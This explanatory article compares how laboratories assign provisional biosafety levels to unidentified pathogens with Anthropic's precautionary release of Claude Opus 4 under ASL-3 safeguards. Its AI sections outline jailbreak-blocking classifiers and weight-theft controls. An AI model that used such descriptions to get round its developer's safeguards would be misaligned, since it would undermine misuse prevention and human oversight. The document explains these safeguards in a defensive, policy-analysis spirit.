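# Handling unknown pathogens and untested AI models at a higher safety level as a precaution

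## Safety levels and the problem of an unknown hazard

Provisional classification means assigning a safety level to something before its danger is known, and confirming or changing that level when evidence arrives. Microbiology laboratories do this with unidentified specimens and newly discovered viruses. Since 2025, some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have done it with new models, applying stricter safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability through testing.

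A laboratory may grow a virus from the blood of a patient with a fever, test for the likely causes and find no match. The virus could be a mild one that the tests missed or a relative of Ebola virus. The staff must still decide where to keep the vial, who may open it and what that person should wear.

A company might find that its new AI model does clearly better than its predecessor on tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. These tests are proxies, since nobody will ask volunteers to build a weapon. The scores do not show that the model could give a novice serious help, but they do not rule it out either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and released it under stricter safeguards while testing continued.

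Researchers have to handle an unknown virus to identify it and run an untested AI model to measure what it can do, so they must choose a safety level before they know enough to justify the choice.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists use two scales, each numbered from 1 to 4. A *risk group* ranks a pathogen by the harm it can do to people and communities. A *biosafety level* (BSL) is a set of laboratory practices, equipment and building features for handling pathogens.

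The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids (April 2024) define four risk groups by what an agent does to a healthy adult. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist, and Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually neither. *Interim Clinical Laboratory Guideline for Biological Safety* (Buchan, Relich and Mahlen, 2019) describes a second scheme, from the American Biological Safety Association, that also considers how easily an agent spreads inside a laboratory.

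Assigning a level under either scheme requires knowledge of the hazard. Placing a virus in Risk Group 3 rather than 4, for example, requires knowing whether a drug or vaccine works against it, and nobody knows that about a virus that has not yet been named.

At biosafety level 1 (BSL-1), people work on an open bench. Labster's teaching page *Summary of biosafety level* says BSL-2 safety equipment includes lab coats, gloves, face protection where needed, and biological safety cabinets, which are ventilated enclosures that filter the air they give off. BSL-3 adds respiratory protection. For BSL-4, North Dakota State University's copy of a chart from the fifth edition of the US biosafety manual calls for a separate building or isolated zone with its own air supply and exhaust. Staff there work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air, and shower before they leave.

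St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* limits BSL-1 to well-characterized agents that are not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults. An unidentified virus is not well characterized, so it cannot be handled on the open bench at BSL-1, even if it later turns out to be harmless.

An agent's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level it needs, because the risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the person who carries it out. The World Health Organization (WHO) acknowledges in the foreword to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) that earlier editions encouraged the mistake of matching the two scales number for number, Risk Group 3 with BSL-3 and so on. WHO distinguishes a *hazard*, anything with the potential to cause harm, from a *risk*, which combines the likelihood of an incident with the severity of the harm. In its example,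 a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood.

The anthrax bacterium shows how far the scales can diverge. Buchan and colleagues consider BSL-2 precautions safe for patient specimens and cultures unless staff use high concentrations or produce aerosols, because the infective spores form only under particular conditions, such as a shortage of nutrients. Soil samples are more likely to contain spores, and laboratories that routinely handle them may want to use BSL-3. The same guideline also varies the level with the type of work for the viruses that cause hemorrhagic fevers, calling for BSL-3 precautions for specimens and restricting pure cultures to BSL-4 laboratories.

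Even when a laboratory does not know what agent is in a sample, it can lower the risk by doing less with the sample. Buchan and colleagues, for example, advise hospital laboratories that suspect a bioterrorism agent to run only the minimum number of tests needed to rule it out, so that they do not grow large volumes of dangerous material.

The fourth edition of WHO's manual has since replaced risk groups and biosafety levels with an assessment of each activity, according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021). ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* reports that the material on BSL-2 and BSL-3 now comes under "heightened control measures", and BSL-4 under "maximum containment measures". US guidance keeps the four levels, but the current manual, CDC's *Biosafety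 in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory and also relies on risk assessment.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic introduced its numbered *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs) in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, less than three years after WHO gave up numbered levels. Anthropic said in the announcement that it had modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Under the policy, the company commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

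Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the scheme worked under version 2.2 of the policy. A *capability threshold* is an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it, and an ASL is a set of safeguards. The most relevant threshold here is CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The test is *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with the model's help than without it. ASL-2 was Anthropic's baseline at the time, CBRN-3 required the stricter ASL-3, and ASL-4 was stricter still. An "ASL-3 model" is one that its developer handles under ASL-3 safeguards, much as a "BSL-4 virus" is one that laboratories handle at BSL-4.

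Each ASL standard has two parts. One of them, the Deployment Standard, limits what users can get from the model. At ASL-3 it requires safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic mainly uses *classifiers* for this, which are separate models that check inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. For Claude Opus 4, the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past both the model's own refusals and the classifiers. Anthropic also monitors use after the fact, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and can exempt vetted users from some of the blocking.

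The Security Standard protects the model's *weights*, the trained numbers that determine what the model can do, against theft. The Deployment Standard depends on it, because the classifiers run on the developer's computers and are not part of the weights, so a thief could run the model elsewhere without any monitoring. The controls Anthropic describes include requiring a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the weights are very large, this limit would slow a theft and give the company time to notice. The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It does not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, because Anthropic reasons that a model at this level would not add much to what they can already do.

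A capability threshold therefore plays roughly the same role as a risk group, and an ASL roughly the same role as a biosafety level. However, WHO defines *biosafety* as the prevention of unintentional exposure or release, and *biosecurity* as protection against theft and misuse. ASL-3 is meant to prevent deliberate misuse and theft, so despite its name it has more in common with biosecurity. Hazard and handling are also linked more tightly than in a laboratory. A pathogen can require BSL-2 for one procedure and BSL-3 for another, whereas a model that crosses the CBRN-3 threshold requires the full set of ASL-3 safeguards. The exemptions for vetted users are the closest the scheme comes to a laboratory's practice of adjusting precautions to the person and the task.

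### The parts of a provisional classification

A provisional classification has a trigger, a level and some evidence that would end it.

The *trigger* is the fact that moves an agent or a model out of ordinary treatment. According to the North Dakota State University chart of the US manual's fifth edition, one trigger for BSL-4 is a close or identical antigenic relationship to an agent that already requires that level. The immune system responds to two such agents in much the same way, which suggests that they are related but doesn't prove that they are equally dangerous. Another trigger is that the agent is a related one with an unknown risk of transmission. For Claude Opus 4, the trigger was a set of test results clearly better than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged to be safely below the threshold. In both fields the warning comes from a comparison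 with the nearest known relative, although the new virus resembles something dangerous and the new model performed better than something judged safe.

When a hazard is unknown, the safety level has to be based on something else. The BSL-4 rule uses the level of the dangerous relative. For organisms that combine genetic material from several sources, NIH suggests first considering the highest risk group among the sources and assuming at the outset that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. In the United States, an expert group, the Subcommittee on Arbovirus Laboratory Safety (SALS), has assigned containment levels to insect-borne and related viruses. Anthropic moved up one level for Claude Opus 4, to ASL-3, after determining that the model did not need ASL-4.

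The evidence that ends a provisional safety level comes from *characterization*, which means finding out what an agent or a model can do through identification, experiment or testing. It can confirm the level or lead to a *step-down*, a move to a lower one. Under the rule in Florida State University's *BSL-4*, laboratory work may continue at that level or a lower one once there are sufficient data. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Claude Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2 protections. Neither the BSL-4 rule nor Anthropic's document sets a deadline for the evidence, so a provisional level can last as long as nobody does the work.

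Provisional classification reverses the usual burden of proof. Ordinarily, an agent's safety level goes up after someone shows that it is dangerous. Under a provisional classification, an agent or model starts at the higher level and can move down only after a *rule-out*, a judgment backed by tests that it does not belong there. Buchan and colleagues explain that hospital laboratories must send a sample to a better-equipped reference laboratory if they cannot rule out a bioterrorism agent. Anthropic similarly wrote that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3.

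### Two ways to be wrong

A provisional level can err in two directions. *Over-classification* is applying a higher level than the hazard needs, and *under-classification* is applying a lower one. With only two levels to choose from, the possibilities are these:

| | The hazard needs the higher level | The hazard needs only the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher level applied** | Right: the protection matches the danger | Over-classification: precautions without a matching danger |
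| **Lower level applied** | Under-classification: a danger without matching precautions | Right: work proceeds without needless burden |

Decision-makers choose a safety level before they know how dangerous the virus or model is, and they may never find out.

Classifying a hazard too low or too high can do harm. Under-classification can lead to a laboratory-acquired infection, which may then spread to people outside. With an AI model, it can give anyone with an account access to a dangerous capability. Over-classification slows work and can also weaken safety. Buchan and colleagues warn against precautions that interfere with routine work, because staff find them hard to follow consistently. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will sometimes block legitimate requests and that they add computing costs.

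The outcome alone does not show which cell a decision fell into. A laboratory may handle a lethal virus at BSL-2 for a year without an infection and still have under-classified it. WHO cites a review in which human factors, rather than failures of engineering controls, caused most recent laboratory-associated infections, so people can also fall ill in a laboratory that chose the correct level. An uneventful period at the higher level is even less informative, since it would look much the same whether the agent was harmless or dangerous but well contained.

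The table also classifies each decision using facts that were unknown at the time, which is a hard standard for a rule designed to work without them. Suppose a laboratory keeps ten newly found relatives of a BSL-4 virus at BSL-4 and learns over several years that nine are mild. Under the table's criteria, nine of these decisions were errors and one was correct. Whether the rule was good depends on how the burden of needlessly keeping nine viruses at BSL-4 compares with what would have happened if someone had opened the tenth vial at BSL-2.

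## How laboratories handle unidentified specimens and new agents

The laboratory with ten vials knew that its viruses were relatives of a BSL-4 agent. Most unidentified microbes arrive with much less information, in a patient's blood or sputum sent for diagnosis. Hospital laboratories process these specimens every day at level 2, and their staff take stricter precautions only when they suspect a dangerous agent. Laboratories that set out to grow an unidentified virus instead start at level 3 and relax their precautions after they have identified it.

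### Hospital laboratories act on suspicion

University Health Network/Mount Sinai Hospital's *Suspect Risk Group 3_4 Biosafety Manual* (2024) sets out the procedure of a hospital laboratory in Toronto. The laboratory is licensed for Containment Level 2, Canada's counterpart of BSL-2, which covers most Risk Group 2 organisms. Because it takes in unknown specimens, it will sometimes grow a Risk Group 3 organism unexpectedly. US guidance calls a hospital laboratory in this position a *sentinel laboratory*. Its staff have to notice when they may have a dangerous agent and then rule it out or refer it, but they do not have to identify it.

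Level 2 already includes some precaution against the unknown. In the *Agent Summary Statements* of BMBL, the current US manual, CDC and NIH tell laboratory staff to presume that all blood specimens contain retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Staff therefore wear gloves and handle needles as carefully with every specimen as they would with infected blood. That presumption suits infections that spread through needles and splashes. For rarer microbes that infect people through the air, hospital laboratories depend on warning signs.

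Sometimes the doctor warns the laboratory by naming a suspected disease on the request. If the request names Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, the Toronto laboratory runs no other microbiology tests on the spinal fluid. Otherwise a technologist has to notice warning signs under the microscope or on a culture plate. Small Gram-negative rods, which turn pink in the routine Gram stain, could be the bacteria that cause brucellosis, tularemia, plague, melioidosis or glanders. Large spore-forming rods that stain purple, grow quickly and leave the red blood cells in the plate intact could be anthrax. A white mould that appears after three or more days on a plate containing cycloheximide, a drug that holds back many common moulds, could be *Histoplasma* or *Coccidioides*, whose spores infect the lungs. Ordinary bacteria and moulds can look like this too, so many false alarms are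 likely.

When the sign is a small Gram-negative rod, the Toronto staff proceed as follows:

1. The technologist tells a senior colleague and keeps the patient's samples off the automated line that spreads specimens on plates and incubates them.
2. Staff work on the samples inside a biological safety cabinet. They seal all the relevant plates from that patient with film, pull out any that are already in the machine, and label them with an alert.
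3. They incubate the sealed plates separately until something grows, keeping blood cultures for 21 days. Anyone who handles the plates after sealing does so inside the cabinet, wearing gloves and an N95 respirator.
4. If suspicious growth appears, they run two quick chemical tests, for the enzymes oxidase and catalase, and stop there.
5. Senior staff tell the biosafety officer and the microbiologist, warn the rest of the laboratory, and send the isolate to the provincial public health laboratory. The plates wait in a marked basket until that laboratory reports back.

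At the fourth step the staff may not use MALDI-TOF, the mass spectrometer that many laboratories rely on to identify a bacterium within minutes. In BMBL, CDC and NIH give two reasons for caution. Automated systems can misidentify these species, and the usual sample preparation puts live bacteria on a plate in the open laboratory. They recommend killing the bacteria in a tube first. To protect staff from infection, the laboratory gives up its fastest means of identification when it most needs to identify the specimen.

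The number of tests staff may run depends on what they suspect. For possible anthrax, the Toronto laboratory tests for catalase and motility (whether the bacteria swim). The anthrax bacterium produces catalase and does not swim. If a colony lacks catalase or swims, staff return the culture to routine processing. Otherwise, they stop testing and refer it. They run no tests on a suspicious mould and do not even make a smear, presumably because disturbing the culture could release spores. The bacterium that causes meningitis belongs to Risk Group 2, but staff open its cultures only in a safety cabinet because an infection can be so serious.

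A rule-out of this kind covers only the agents it was designed to detect. CDC and NIH note that *Bacillus cereus* biovar *anthracis*, a variety of a related bacterium, can cause an illness similar to inhalation anthrax, and that no rapid test separates it from other *Bacillus* species. Ruling out anthrax in a colony therefore does not rule out every agent that can cause an anthrax-like disease.

In US guidance, the safety level also depends on suspicion, although experts disagree about how much suspicion should change it. For anthrax, CDC and NIH recommend BSL-2 when staff first put a clinical sample on a plate, and BSL-3 practices for further culture and analysis as soon as they suspect the bacterium. Buchan and colleagues would generally keep suspected cultures at BSL-2. Under both positions, a specimen that no one suspects stays at BSL-2. Under the US manual, work on an unknown powder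 from a place contaminated with anthrax starts at BSL-3, because the powder's origin is reason enough for suspicion.

This approach protects staff only once they recognise a warning sign, and they can be exposed before then, as has happened with brucellosis. In laboratory animals, 10 to 100 of the bacteria are enough to cause infection, and many infections among laboratory workers appear to come from mishandling or misidentifying the organism. BMBL describes hospital staff who fell ill after sniffing cultures or working with them on an open bench. In another case, laboratories mishandled a proficiency sample, a specimen sent out to check their skills, and exposed 916 workers to a vaccine strain that can cause disease in people.

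### Why virus isolation starts at a higher level

To isolate a virus, staff put part of a sample into living cells or an animal and let any virus in it multiply. The signs that alert a hospital technologist are little help, because a Gram stain does not show viruses and cells damaged by one virus can look much like cells damaged by another. By the time staff identify the virus, they have grown far more of it than the patient's sample contained.

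The Subcommittee on Arbovirus Laboratory Safety (1978), or SALS, recommended that laboratories handle specimens for virus isolation at Containment Level 3B or higher until they had identified the virus, and then handle it at the level assigned to its group. SALS divided level 3 in two. At 3A, staff handle all infectious material in safety cabinets, in a room with restricted access and air that flows inwards. At 3B, they also change all their clothing, and high-efficiency filters clean the exhaust air. If information about disease in the area suggested a virus from the most dangerous group, or one that the US Department of Agriculture restricts, SALS advised isolating it at level 4 instead.

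The American Committee on Arthropod-Borne Viruses had set up SALS in response to infections among people who worked with arboviruses, which are viruses spread by insects and ticks. According to BMBL, the committee had found that these infections usually happened by routes that do not occur in nature, such as needle injuries and aerosols. Laboratory-adapted strains could still make people ill, and infections were becoming more frequent as more laboratories worked with newly identified viruses. A virus that reached people only through mosquito bites in nature could infect laboratory workers through the air. Knowing how a disease spread in nature was therefore not enough to decide how to handle the virus, and SALS also needed to know what had happened in laboratories.

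### Measuring laboratory experience

SALS drew up a check list in February 1976 and sent it to laboratories around the world. For each virus, a laboratory reported how often it had handled the virus (once, 2 to 20 times, or more than 20 times), in which of five types of facility, and how many of its people were at risk, became ill, or developed antibodies without illness. By October, 158 of the 490 check lists (32 per cent) had come back. The response rate was 75 per cent among the Australian laboratories on the mailing lists but only 21 per cent among the European ones. Only nine of the 47 laboratories on the list for arenaviruses, the family that includes Lassa virus, replied. *Agent Summary Statements*, a 1999 account from CDC's Office of Health and Safety, describes a survey of 585 laboratories, possibly because SALS went on collecting information before it published its final recommendations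 in 1980.

A count of infections means little without some idea of how much work lay behind it. Nobody would expect an infection with a virus that one person had handled twice. SALS therefore calculated an *experience number* for each virus to serve as the denominator under the infection counts for each type of facility. In each laboratory, it multiplied the number of people at risk by a factor for how often the laboratory had handled the virus, and then added up the results:

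experience = (people at risk × frequency factor), summed over all laboratories

The factor was 2 for a virus handled 2 to 20 times and 20 for one handled more often. Some entries in the survey tables are as low as 1, which implies a factor of 1 for a virus handled once. The Subcommittee on Arbovirus Laboratory Safety illustrated the method with 14 laboratories that had worked with an imaginary virus x. Grouped by size and frequency, they look like this:

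| People at risk | Frequency factor | Experience per laboratory | Number of laboratories | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| 21 | 20 | 420 | 2 | 840 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| **Total** | | | **14** | **1,490** |

Two laboratories, with 21 people each, together account for more than half of the total. The laboratory with 100 people at risk contributes less than either of them because it handled the virus less often.

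The number is a rough estimate. Each factor is at or just below the bottom of its range, so a laboratory that handled a virus 500 times counts the same as one that handled it 21 times. If every laboratory that answered "2 to 20" had meant 20, the example would total 3,560 instead of 1,490. But the method also treats everyone at risk as exposed each time, which overstates the experience of a large laboratory where only a few people opened the vials. When replies are missing, unreported experience makes a virus look less familiar than it is and raises its level, while unreported infections make it look safer and lower its level.

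SALS combined these counts with what it knew about disease in nature, and sorted the viruses into hazard groups:

| Hazard group | Natural disease in adults | Infections in laboratories | Containment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, with infection common in the population | None, with extensive laboratory experience | 1 |
| 2 | None, or mild and self-limited | None, or uncommon and not by aerosol, with extensive laboratory experience | 2 |
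| 3A | Potentially severe, or no information | By aerosol but uncommon, or too little experience to assess the risk | 3A |
| 3B | Potentially severe | By aerosol, and common without a vaccine | 3B |
| 4 | Usually severe | Occur | 4A if staff are immune; 4A or 4B if they are not |

A fifth group held viruses restricted by the Department of Agriculture. SALS also placed some viruses at level 3 to protect livestock. It used 3A for viruses found in domestic animals in other countries and 3B for viruses that made those animals ill.

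SALS did not say in the table how large an experience number had to be to count as "extensive", or how small to count as "inadequate", so readers could not reproduce a rating from the survey figures alone. The committee also did not always follow its own criteria. It put the Naples strain of sandfly fever virus in group 2 because the disease is mild and laboratory infections had not come through the air, although it acknowledged that laboratories had not reported enough experience with the virus to qualify.

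The criteria put the burden of proof on those who want to handle a virus at a lower level. A virus needs a record of extensive laboratory work to enter groups 1 and 2, and a virus without one goes to 3A even if nobody has ever caught it. An unidentified virus starts one step higher, at 3B, probably because it could turn out to be any of the viruses in the catalogue.

### Insufficient experience as a reason for BSL-3

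Later editions of the US manual replaced the hazard groups with biosafety levels and gave each rating a short code showing the reason for it. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* reproduces the key to these codes, with recommendations dating from 2005. The code IE means insufficient experience with a virus "in laboratory facilities with low biocontainment".

Experience at low biocontainment matters because people staying healthy behind good containment is weak evidence that they would stay healthy without it. Two related viruses from the 1976 survey illustrate this. Aura virus had an experience number of 448, but 422 of that came from laboratories that kept the air pressure low around the work and filtered any air they recirculated. Only 21 came from the two types of facility with the least containment. For Sindbis virus, those two types contributed 2,925. Neither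 virus had caused a recorded laboratory illness, but SALS rated Aura 3A and Sindbis 2.

Laboratories that follow the rating work with a virus coded IE only at BSL-3, so they do not gain the low-containment experience that would show whether BSL-2 is enough. The Office of Health and Safety wrote in 1999 that SALS re-evaluated a virus whenever someone reported more experience with it. The evidence for re-evaluation has to come from work done before the rating or at higher containment, from laboratories that ignore the rating, or from other sources such as animal studies. By 1999, SALS had placed 342 arboviruses at BSL-2 and 184 at BSL-3, though some of the 184 were there because they were known to be dangerous or threatened livestock.

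Extensive experience can also mislead. Semliki Forest virus had an experience number of nearly 3,000 in the 1976 survey, with no recorded illness. The Subcommittee on Arbovirus Laboratory Safety (SALS) had read about a possible link to brain disease in horses in Senegal but found the evidence thin. It left the virus in group 2, adding "(provisional?)" to its explanatory note. The first report of a laboratory worker falling ill with the virus came in 1979, and the worker died. CDC's *Arboviruses and Arenaviruses Assigned to Biosafety Level 3* (1999) warned against treating the case as typical, since an unusual route of infection, a high dose, a weakened patient or a mutated strain may have played a part. By then SALS rated the virus BSL-3 but considered BSL-2 safe for most work with it. A large experience number shows that illness is rare under the usual conditions of work but gives much less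 assurance about unusual ones.

### Provisional ratings and dangerous relatives

The virus-by-virus list of 1978 has separate columns for recommended and provisional ratings. The Subcommittee on Arbovirus Laboratory Safety described the list as subject to change and left out viruses registered after the 1976 survey because it had too little information about them. A provisional rating could be less strict than a recommended one. For example, the subcommittee recommended group 4 for Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever virus but gave the West African strains a provisional 3B.

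A close relationship to a dangerous virus became a reason for a provisional rating. The code A4 marks a virus that SALS placed at BSL-4 because of "the close antigenic relationship with a known BSL-4 agent plus insufficient experience". Both conditions are required, so enough laboratory experience can end the rating. In the 2005 wording that UNC reproduces, the relationship had to be antigenic, meaning based on the immune response. According to BMBL, CDC and NIH now also accept a genetic relationship. Researchers can identify one from a genetic sequence, so a new virus can receive a provisional BSL-4 rating before anyone has grown it.

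Another code, A7, gives a virus the same level as its relatives, whichever level that is, if it is closely related to a group of three or more viruses that all have the same rating. One BSL-4 relative is therefore enough to raise an unfamiliar virus to BSL-4, while inheriting a lower level requires a whole group. This difference fits the greater harm that could come from rating a virus too low.

The US manual contains exceptions in the other direction. Researchers have found many viruses that seem to infect only insects and other arthropods, and CDC and NIH put all of them in Risk Group 2 based on the few that researchers have studied closely. Ratings for relatives of rabies virus vary by species. Seven of the 14 species in the group that includes rabies have no documented human case, and four of those seven are at BSL-3, a level above rabies itself. Rabies is nearly always fatal once symptoms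 begin, but vaccination protects laboratory staff, and scientists know far more about it than about its relatives.

### How the rule for unknown viruses became weaker

In 1999, CDC still gave laboratories a default level for unidentified material, under the heading "Biocontainment of Infectious Unknowns". It told them to handle all unknown samples at BSL-3 unless there was evidence that the agent spread by aerosol, which required BSL-4. For viruses already isolated from patients, it called for BSL-3 with extra precautions, or preferably BSL-4, unless the laboratory was confident that the agent did *not* infect people by aerosol. So without information on aerosol spread, an unknown sample stayed at BSL-3, but a virus isolated from a patient preferably went to BSL-4. The difference makes sense because the patient's illness already shows that the virus can infect people.

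The 2005 wording in UNC is less specific. It directs laboratories to assign a newly recognized arbovirus "a higher biosafety level" because nobody has enough experience with it, but does not say which level. In the sixth edition of BMBL, CDC and NIH only advise investigators to consider additional safety measures when there is too little experience to characterize the risk. They leave the choice to an assessment by the laboratory director, the institution's biosafety officer and committee, and outside experts where necessary.

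CDC and NIH link this change to better methods and equipment. Researchers can now determine how a new virus is related to known ones with less work and less exposure, and safety cabinets and respirators have improved since the SALS survey. The agencies also want the level to reflect the planned work, so a purely genetic analysis could need different precautions from an experiment that puts the virus into animals or mosquitoes. This makes the starting level less predictable. Under the 1978 rule, two laboratories with the same unidentified virus would both have started at 3B or above, but today they could choose different levels and both be following the guidance.

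The stricter defaults still apply to viruses that experts have already reviewed. BMBL keeps listed arboviruses at BSL-3 when laboratories have too little experience with them, regardless of what is known about the severity of the disease, and close relatives of BSL-4 agents at provisional BSL-4. So a virus has a firmer default once it is listed than in the weeks after its discovery, when people know least about it.

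Laboratories can also add precautions that fall between two levels when they suspect a more dangerous agent. A BSL-3 laboratory may receive a specimen from a patient with a hemorrhagic fever that doctors believe to be dengue or yellow fever. If the patient fell ill in Africa, the Middle East or South America, the specimen could instead contain a virus that laboratories usually handle at BSL-4. CDC and NIH suggest that the BSL-3 laboratory add better respiratory protection, filtered exhaust air and a shower on leaving. These give staff some protection against the less likely virus without requiring a BSL-4 laboratory for every case of dengue.

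Unlike the US manual, the fourth edition of WHO's manual has no numbered biosafety levels, so a laboratory cannot assign an unknown virus to BSL-3 by default. Instead, staff who know little about the agent have to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and the result depends heavily on how cautious they are.

### Andes virus in Europe

In 2026, laboratories applied these rules during an outbreak of Andes virus, which was known but unfamiliar to most of the laboratories that had to test for it. Andes virus is a hantavirus, one of a family that people usually catch from rodents. It occurs naturally in Argentina and Chile, kills roughly 20 to 40 per cent of patients, and is the only hantavirus with documented spread from person to person. The cruise ship *Hondius* left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April with 147 people on board and later travelled to Europe, where its passengers were evacuated.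 *Andes virus reaches Europe* (Sberna, Pályi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 people had fallen ill by 2 July and three of them had died.

An early blood sample from such a patient would not alert a technologist. The illness begins with fever, muscle aches and headache, much like influenza, and a Gram stain does not show the virus. The technologist has to be warned by the patient's history, as when a doctor names a suspected disease on the request form.

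Many laboratories could not have ruled out Andes virus by themselves. On 9 May the European Union's reference laboratories for this type of virus sent out a survey, and 29 laboratories in 24 countries answered within two days. Laboratories in 17 of those countries could detect the virus through its genetic material or through antibodies, and the other seven countries had neither method. In response, the reference laboratories distributed control materials for tests and gave advice on biosafety.

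Even with a test, ruling out infection takes time. Doctors can find the virus's genetic material in blood 5 to 15 days before symptoms, but the incubation period after contact with another patient ranges from 9 to 40 days. WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control therefore warn that a negative result during incubation does not exclude infection. Antibody tests can be negative early in the illness, and they can give false positives because they often react to related hantaviruses that circulate in Europe. One of the better methods, a genetic test on white blood cells, detected 94.9 per cent of infections.

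For laboratory work, Sberna and colleagues advise treating Andes virus as a Risk Group 3 pathogen. It comes close to NIH's definition of Risk Group 4 because it causes lethal disease and has no authorised vaccine or specific treatment of proven benefit. Following WHO, they call for at least BSL-3 whenever a laboratory grows the virus. They also prefer BSL-3 for inactivating patient specimens, which means killing any virus in them before testing. WHO's guidance on this virus still uses biosafety levels, although its general manual has abandoned them.

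A laboratory with only BSL-2 facilities may inactivate specimens in exceptional cases, using a validated procedure and after a documented risk assessment. It should do this work in a Class III cabinet, a sealed box that staff reach into through attached gloves, or in another fully closed device, and reserve the more common, open-fronted Class II cabinet for strictly limited procedures with additional controls. In 1978, SALS similarly accepted level 3 experiments in a level 2 laboratory if staff followed all level 3 practices and worked entirely inside Class III cabinets.

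Inactivation also lets a laboratory reduce its precautions before it has identified the virus. Once a validated method has killed whatever virus the specimen contained, staff can extract and test its genetic material with much less risk, whether it turns out to be Andes virus or influenza. The dangerous part is then the short period between opening the tube and completing the inactivation, when Sberna and colleagues apply the strictest controls.

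## Why Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards and said it had not determined whether the model needed them. A genetic test can find Andes virus in a blood sample, leaving doubt mostly about timing, but Anthropic had no comparable test for Claude Opus 4. It had a written description of a dangerous ability, and exams, trials and expert opinions that gave indirect evidence about whether the model had that ability.

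### The rule for models that Anthropic could not rule out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had taken effect eight days earlier. Under this policy, a model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold if it can give people who have only a basic scientific or technical education significant help with acquiring, making or using CBRN weapons. Anthropic compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. The company conceded that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure where to draw the line. It kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

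To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it was still far enough below the threshold. This duty applied to any model notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. One sign of that was a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Another was six months of accumulated refinements. Anthropic then had to do four things:

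1. Map the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model.
2. Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
3. Try to draw out the model's best performance with its safety training removed, as a determined attacker might.
4. Forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing.

If it could not make its case, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A footnote allows for models that are "not demonstrably close to the Capability Threshold" but that the company still cannot rule out to its satisfaction. The clause and footnote were already in version 2.1, from March 2025, so Anthropic did not write the rule for Claude Opus 4.

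A model under this clause needs ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment to confirm that it does not need ASL-4. If the safeguards are not ready, the policy allows interim measures, such as switching users to a less capable model for certain topics. If those are not enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model, and it must delete the weights if it cannot protect them.

### Anthropic's reasons for acting early

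Anthropic chose stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 before it had finished testing the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stayed under ASL-2, but it did somewhat better than earlier models on proxy tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its next models to come near the threshold for ASL-3 or cross it. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary".

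In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it wanted to be ready to apply the protections before it had to. It also expected to revise them repeatedly and wanted to get started. The company added that its policy allowed it to release a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed.

The second reason makes most sense for safeguards that nobody has yet run at scale. BSL-3 laboratories rely on decades of experience with airflow and safety cabinets, but Anthropic was deploying these classifiers publicly for the first time. It expected mistakes and preferred to find them while the danger was still uncertain. Anthropic judged in its 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that implementing the standard had proved feasible.

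Anthropic also had business reasons to prepare early. It argued that a policy that can block a release gives the company a financial motive to finish its safeguards in time. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Kaplan also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but Anthropic thought it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

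### What the tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test can clear a model, because a model that fails it lacks something an attacker would need. A rule-in test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, but it is harder to run and usually involves human volunteers. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, so a good score could mean that the company could no longer rule out danger, but it didn't prove that the model was dangerous.

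The company tested several versions of each model during training, including versions without safety training, and used the best score from any version in its internal report. A second team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the decision.

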